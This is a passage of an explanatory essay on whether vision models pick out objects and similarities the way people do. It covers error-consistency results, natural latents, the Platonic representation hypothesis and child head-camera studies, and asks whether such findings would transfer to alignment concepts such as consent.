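Accuracy shows how often a model is right, but not whether it finds the same pictures hard as people do. Error consistency measures the second property. If c is the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, then

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose a model names 90% of the pictures correctly and a person 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the pictures and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so e, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.74. If they actually agree on 0.87 of the pictures, κ is (0.87 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.5. In a set of 200 pictures, both would be wrong on 17, compared with 4 expected by chance.

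Athreya and Malladi compared each model with ten people who had named the same 80 silhouettes in an earlier study by Robert Geirhos's group. The average κ between two of these people, which serves as the noise ceiling, was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

Differences in accuracy limit the maximum κ. MAE, a masked model, named only 39% of the silhouettes correctly, compared with 72% for people, so the two had to disagree on at least 33% of the answers. With an expected agreement of 0.45, MAE's κ could not exceed 0.22/0.55, or 0.40. Even if its errors had followed the human pattern as closely as possible, its κ would have been below the human level. The supervised transformer was right 76% of the time, so its limit was about 0.89.

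Relative to these limits, MAE's 0.19 is no worse than the supervised model's 0.22, and the difference is tiny for a test of 80 pictures. BEiT and MAE therefore ranked low mostly because they were bad at naming silhouettes, and their rank doesn't show that their errors were especially unlike people's. A third masked model, EVA-02, reached 73% accuracy and a κ of 0.37, but its training target came from CLIP, so it had learned indirectly from text.

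### Four grouping tasks and 45 models

The silhouettes belong to a larger set of tests that Athreya and Malladi published in August 2026. In the second test, a model picks the odd colour out of three. In the third, it picks the odd object out of three photographs. In the fourth, it judges how many differently coloured groups of dots a scatterplot contains. The researchers took the human answers from published experiments, except for the scatterplots, where they had only a rough range for the number of colours people can keep apart.

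The 45 models were the 15 encoders, 7 open vision-language models and 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rankings from different tasks agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. BEiT had the lowest error consistency on silhouettes but the highest score of all 45 models on the scatterplots, at 92.5%. MAE was third among the encoders at picking the odd colour and second to last at picking the odd object.

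Not all of these tasks test grouping in the Gestalt sense. Athreya and Malladi treat silhouettes as a test of closure, but a filled silhouette has a complete outline, with no gap to close. Choosing the odd one out of three photographed objects depends more on what the objects are than on how a scene divides into units. Weak correlations between such different tasks are unsurprising, but they are still a reason not to treat a high score on any one task as a sign of generally human-like vision.

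On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Thirty of those 34 had a lower error consistency with people than people had with each other, with a median of 78% of the human level. The four exceptions were all closed models:

| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
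| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |

With so few pictures, even the highest score is consistent with the human level, and the top score among 45 models is usually partly due to chance. It is also within the human range, since the most typical of the ten people scored 0.616 when compared with the other nine.

Later releases did not reliably come closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but their error consistency was only 0.329 and 0.389. The newest models in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, predate the leading systems of December 2026, so these results are a poor guide to how those systems would do.

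Athreya and Malladi conclude that human-like grouping comes from the training recipe rather than from accuracy or scale. The closed models can't support the claim about recipes, because their developers don't disclose enough to compare their training. Among the encoders, error consistency on silhouettes averaged 0.284 for the six supervised models and 0.285 for the five self-supervised ones. Scores varied far more within each group, from 0.20 to 0.37 for the supervised models and from 0.17 to 0.44 for the self-supervised ones. The encoders also differed in size and design, so even a large difference between the groups would have been hard to attribute to labels.

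### Claims that hold across measures

Self-supervised models see objects more as people do on some measures but not on others. On silhouettes, the self-supervised models MAE and DINOv2 differ from each other much more than MAE differs from the supervised transformer. MAE's rank also varies by test, from near the top for scrambled layouts to the middle for the two-dot task and last for the same-object probe.

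The evidence for DINOv2 is more consistent. DINOv2 beat supervised transformers in the same-object and two-dot tests and on silhouettes, and it was the best encoder at picking the odd colour. Its advantage was small or absent for figure and ground, where DeiT III beat it at the Base size but lost to it at the Large size. DINOv2 was also trained on far more pictures than the supervised models. The original DINO was not, and its lead in the two-dot task was much smaller. Self-distillation probably helps, but its share of DINOv2's lead is unknown.

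The best-supported claim about labels is that training to classify tends to make object structure harder to recover from a network's last layers, rather than preventing the network from learning spatial information. The fine-tuning results, the repair of the last block and the good figure-ground scores from earlier layers all fit this claim, although the same-object probe showed little decline in its one supervised model. Researchers should therefore check a classifier's middle layers before concluding that it doesn't represent objects.

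## Whether success with objects would carry over to other human concepts

An AI system that should avoid harming people, or should act only with their consent, needs some internal counterpart to harm or consent, and researchers would have to find it. Success with mugs and cars is a reason to expect success there only if four premises hold:

1. Convergence: models trained in different ways arrive at nearly the same objects as people.
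2. Origin: they do so because the division into objects is in the world.
3. Discovery: researchers can find the concept in a model without already having labels for it.
4. Transfer: what holds for objects also holds for the concepts that alignment needs.

Most experiments on grouping test convergence. DINOv2 and DINOv3 come fairly close to people on several measures, but even they can confuse neighbouring objects of the same kind. The other premises need different evidence.

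### Temperature and other natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the best-developed case for the origin premise. Under this hypothesis, the world's structure makes certain summaries useful, so very different learners will come to use them. Nobody can track every molecule in a container of gas, but the temperature is enough to predict most of what the gas will do to its surroundings.

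Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this idea precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. They call a latent Λ natural over observations X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the observations are independent of each other once Λ is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

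The other condition, redundancy, is that each observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is small.

Suppose the observations are the molecules in several well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. You can estimate the temperature precisely from any one chunk, so the temperature is redundant. Once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in another, so the temperature also mediates between the chunks. The speed of a single molecule meets neither condition.

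Wentworth and Lorell then consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses determines it. Whatever Bob uses to explain why the two chunks agree must contain the information they share, including the temperature. Only natural latents have this guarantee, and both results still hold when there are small errors in the conditions.

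The idea fits objects defined by motion quite well. If a mug slides without turning, the motion of any one piece reveals the motion of the whole. Once the whole mug's motion is known, small errors in measuring one piece give no information about another. The mug's motion is therefore a natural latent over its pieces, but not over its pieces and a stationary napkin. The idea is harder to apply to still pictures. Wentworth and Lorell mention small patches in a picture of a bicycle, each of which reveals the bicycle's colour, but they use this only to illustrate redundancy. Knowing the colour would not make neighbouring patches independent, because they also share edges and shadows.

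The theorem gives the origin premise less support than it may seem to, because it assumes that both agents have already divided their observations in the same way. For example, someone must pick out the mug's pieces before we can say that the mug's motion is natural over them. A program could search for groups of patches that share a latent, but the theorem doesn't show that all learners would search this way or find the same groups.

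The guarantee would also hold even if Bob had no unit for temperature. The proof allows him to use the first observation itself as his latent, which here is the full list of molecules in one chunk. That list determines the temperature only in the sense that someone could calculate it, much as an image's pixels determine where the mug is. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to represent natural latents more directly, because these are the smallest summaries that explain the observations, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

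### Do models of images and text agree?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that existing models trained on different data and with different targets are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Photographs and captions are both partial records of the same events, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure. The researchers expect convergence because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

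For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, their main measure finds the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of items the two lists have in common, so two out of ten gives 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores only reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

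In a comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. This supports convergence between models, but the measure compares whole images, so two models could agree that two breakfast photographs are similar even if only one model separated the mug from the plate.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when their embeddings are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured how high the scores could get by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Image and text models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

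*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between vision and language models fell sharply as images were added, whereas agreement between models trained on the same type of data held up. The paper concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

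*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) defends part of the original claim. With detailed captions written by people, language models that did better on a general knowledge test agreed more with DINOv3 (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the captions to a tenth of their length, but only 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisier captions. The tests used 1,024 pairs, so the higher scores may still reflect broad categories.

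| Models compared | Images available | Share of ten neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and a language model (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 13.5% |
| The same two models | 15 million | 0.8% |
| DINOv3 and a language model, Wikipedia captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 14.3% |
| DINO models and text-embedding models, detailed captions | 1,024 | Over 30% |
| Two vision models, Wikipedia images | 1,024 | Up to 53.8% |

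Networks can also agree because of their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 on a common measure of similarity). Part of the higher score may be an artefact, because Gröger and colleagues found that this measure rises with network width. Design alone also does not explain success with objects well, since probes for figure and ground did much worse on vision transformers with random weights than on trained ones.

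Some philosophers accept the agreement but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation does not settle what a representation is about. A pattern that appears whenever a photograph contains a mug might represent mugs, or mugs and small bowls, or kitchens. To decide which, researchers need to know how the system uses the pattern.

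### Who chose the pictures

A rival to the origin premise is that models learn to pick out the same objects people do because people took the pictures. *Corner Cases* (2025) points out that photographers tend to put whatever interests them in the middle of the frame. The people who built ImageNet then kept pictures that showed something with a name. A model trained on those pictures might learn which things people find worth photographing.

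This matters most for methods that match different crops of a picture. Two crops of an ImageNet picture usually share an object, but two crops of a street may show a bus and a tree. Training would then make the model represent the bus and the tree more similarly. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) reports that models trained on single objects cut out of COCO's photographs were better at telling objects apart than models trained on the full scenes. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) likewise found that ordinary random crops worked poorly on pictures without a large central object. It proposes taking crops around likely objects instead.

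These results show that framing helps such models learn to pick out objects, but not that they depend on it alone. Masked autoencoders aren't trained to match crops of an image, and models that learn from video can also use motion.

The same doubt applies to agreement between images and text, because people usually chose what to photograph and wrote the descriptions. For example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appeared together in photographs, and used language models to arrange colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. The match may reflect the colours of things in the world, but cameras record three colour values because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. Another human influence, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people.

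### What a child's camera records

Video from cameras on children's heads is a partial test, because nobody composes the frames. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used recordings from three children, about 150 to 200 hours per model, and obtained useful visual representations without labels. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

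Aw and colleagues used BabyView to train the networks that found objects through virtual pokes. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most of their tests. It performed similarly even when trained on each of that child's clips only once, in roughly the order they were recorded. A DINOv3 model trained on single frames did nearly as well at finding movable objects, so motion was not essential for that task. A model can therefore learn a good deal about objects without carefully framed photographs.

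Curated images do seem to make learning easier. Aw and colleagues note that standard self-supervised methods perform much worse when trained on video from children's viewpoints than on curated collections such as ImageNet. Blur and the small number of places a child visits could explain some of the gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of framing alone.

A child's view is also selective. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, used existing head-camera and eye-tracking recordings of 38 toddlers playing with their caregivers and 24 toys. They cut a small square from each video frame and trained networks to give similar embeddings to squares that were close in time. A classifier then named the toys from these embeddings. It was right 86.3% of the time when the squares followed the toddler's gaze, 83.8% when they came from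 the centre of the camera's view, and 73.6% when they came from random places.

Most of the benefit over random squares was already present at the centre of the view, presumably because toddlers turn their heads towards what interests them. They also hold toys and look at them for long periods, which gives a network many successive views of the same thing. Yu and colleagues tested whether the network could recognise a few toys, not whether it could find their outlines, but the result suggests revising the origin premise. The structure may be in the world as seen by a creature that moves its eyes and picks things up. An AI system trained on satellite images or security camera footage would not necessarily see the same structure. Training Aw and colleagues' network on video from a camera that nobody aims, in places where nobody handles anything, would help to separate the two explanations.

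### Finding a concept without its name

Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues come close to testing the discovery premise in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025). They studied CVCL, a model trained like CLIP on about 600,000 frames from one child's camera, paired with what adults said to the child. They found units inside the network that responded to particular kinds of object that the transcribed speech never mentioned, such as rugs. They could use these units' responses to pick out the right picture from four.

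The researchers used the word "rug" to find the model's rug unit, although the model had apparently learned about rugs without it. They used CLIP to compare each unit's responses with a list of 30,427 words, which included the name of every category in the test pictures. Someone whose list lacked "rug" would have given the unit another name or overlooked it. The method gives every unit a label, and Ke and colleagues show that some of the labels are spurious. It found units for just under half of the test categories in CVCL, but also for about 28% in a copy with random weights.

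The study also bears on whether different models converge. CVCL's early layers resembled those of CLIP and of a model trained on ImageNet, but its deeper layers differed considerably. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of things one child sees.

Human infants seem to form categories before they have names for them. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports that two-month-olds' brain activity already differed between categories of pictures. But here, too, the researchers knew which categories to look for.

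Suppose instead that an investigator had never heard of objects and had only a vision model's embeddings. They could still see that patches form clusters, which often end where colours or textures change. With a video model, they could also discover that moving one patch moves some others. But they would not know which of these patterns to call a thing, because they would find the mug, the handle, the mug with its plate, and perhaps the region around an object where Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" concepts are active.

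Several criteria could narrow the choice of groups without labels. The investigator could prefer groups that persist when the threshold changes, that appear in several differently trained models, or that the model uses in its own predictions. Another criterion, based on natural latents, is to prefer groups whose parts share a simple summary and are otherwise independent. None of these settles whether to count a mug and its handle as one thing or two, because both divisions can be stable and useful. The choice then depends on the purpose, since someone clearing the table needs to identify the whole mug, while someone picking it up needs to find the handle.

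A weaker version of the discovery premise is more plausible. The model might supply a short list of candidate divisions, and people could choose between them with a few examples. Even a 10-by-10-pixel image has so many possible divisions that identifying one can take 385 yes-or-no answers. If the model's structure reduced these to 1,000 candidates, answers to ten well-chosen questions could be enough. People would still have to give some reliable answers, and the method works only if the right division is on the list.

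### Similarity between everyday things

Judging similarity goes a step beyond finding outlines, because the edges in a picture don't show how much a goat resembles a sheep. Researchers ask people to rate how similar pairs of things are, measure how close the same pairs are in a model's embeddings, and correlate the two. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people also make.

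In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) asked whether the same features of a model match human judgements for every kind of thing. For each category, such as animals, fruits or furniture, they kept only the features that helped to predict people's ratings. In an earlier study by the same group, this method kept only a fifth of the features in one layer and raised the share of variation explained for animals from 61% to 75% on pairs not used to select the features. In the new study, different categories needed different features, which captured different information. Within a category, very similar pairs also needed different features from less similar ones.

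This modestly supports transfer, since a vision model contains much of what people use to compare animals or chairs. But it counts against the strong form of the discovery premise, because human ratings determined which features to keep. Without those ratings, an investigator would have had no reason to choose one set of features for fruit and another for furniture.

### From mugs to consent

Harm and consent are harder to find than objects. A mug has a visible edge, which people can mark easily and with little disagreement. They can also push the mug to see what moves. Other animals probably see many of the same things. Aw and colleagues could predict activity in macaques' visual cortex from their network's embeddings, which suggests that the network and the macaques share some visual features, though not necessarily objects. Freiesleben notes that animals have some concepts similar to ours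 and others of their own.

A photograph of someone signing a form can look the same whether or not anyone has threatened them. Whether they consented depends on what they understood and what would have happened if they had refused. Labelling such cases is expensive, and informed people may disagree about them. People also use law and argument to revise what counts as consent, so a model that perfectly matched last century's usage could still be wrong today.

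Some of these concepts are largely absent from pictures. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information. Language models are trained on much better evidence about consent than vision models are, but most of the evidence about how models represent objects comes from vision models. Koepke and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that findings about one kind of model will apply in detail to the other.

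Supporters of natural abstractions can reply that consent also leaves many traces, in what people say beforehand, how they behave and whether they complain later. No single trace reveals consent, so it fails the redundancy condition if each trace counts as a separate observation. The bias of a die fails in the same way if each roll counts separately, because one roll gives little information about it. But 500 rolls give a good estimate, and Wentworth and Lorell show that the bias fits their conditions much better when they treat 1,000 rolls as two groups of 500. Pooling the evidence about consent might work in the same way, although someone would have to decide which facts are relevant, whereas any 500 rolls will do for the die.

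Wentworth and Lorell's most persuasive evidence is how people learn words. They point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear it. Children also learn to use "promise" and "unfair" without a definition. This shows that some learners pick up abstract concepts easily, but these learners share a human brain and a human upbringing with their teachers. A sceptic can accept this evidence and still doubt that an AI system would pick out the same few possible meanings.

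Given these differences, objects are an easy case, so we would learn more from failure with them than from success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers had a 95% chance of succeeding with objects if they could also succeed with concepts like consent, and an 80% chance if they couldn't. Someone who began with even odds that researchers could succeed with consent would raise that probability to only 54% after success with objects, but lower it to 20% after failure. The asymmetry holds whenever success with objects is likely either way.

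Concepts of intermediate difficulty would better test whether success with objects carries over to other human concepts. "About to fall" has no outline, but anyone can check it by waiting. "Belongs to her" has no physical test, though people usually agree about it and could label it with little effort. If researchers could find both concepts in models with only a few examples, and show that the models use them, expecting the same for consent would be a much smaller step than expecting it from success with mugs.
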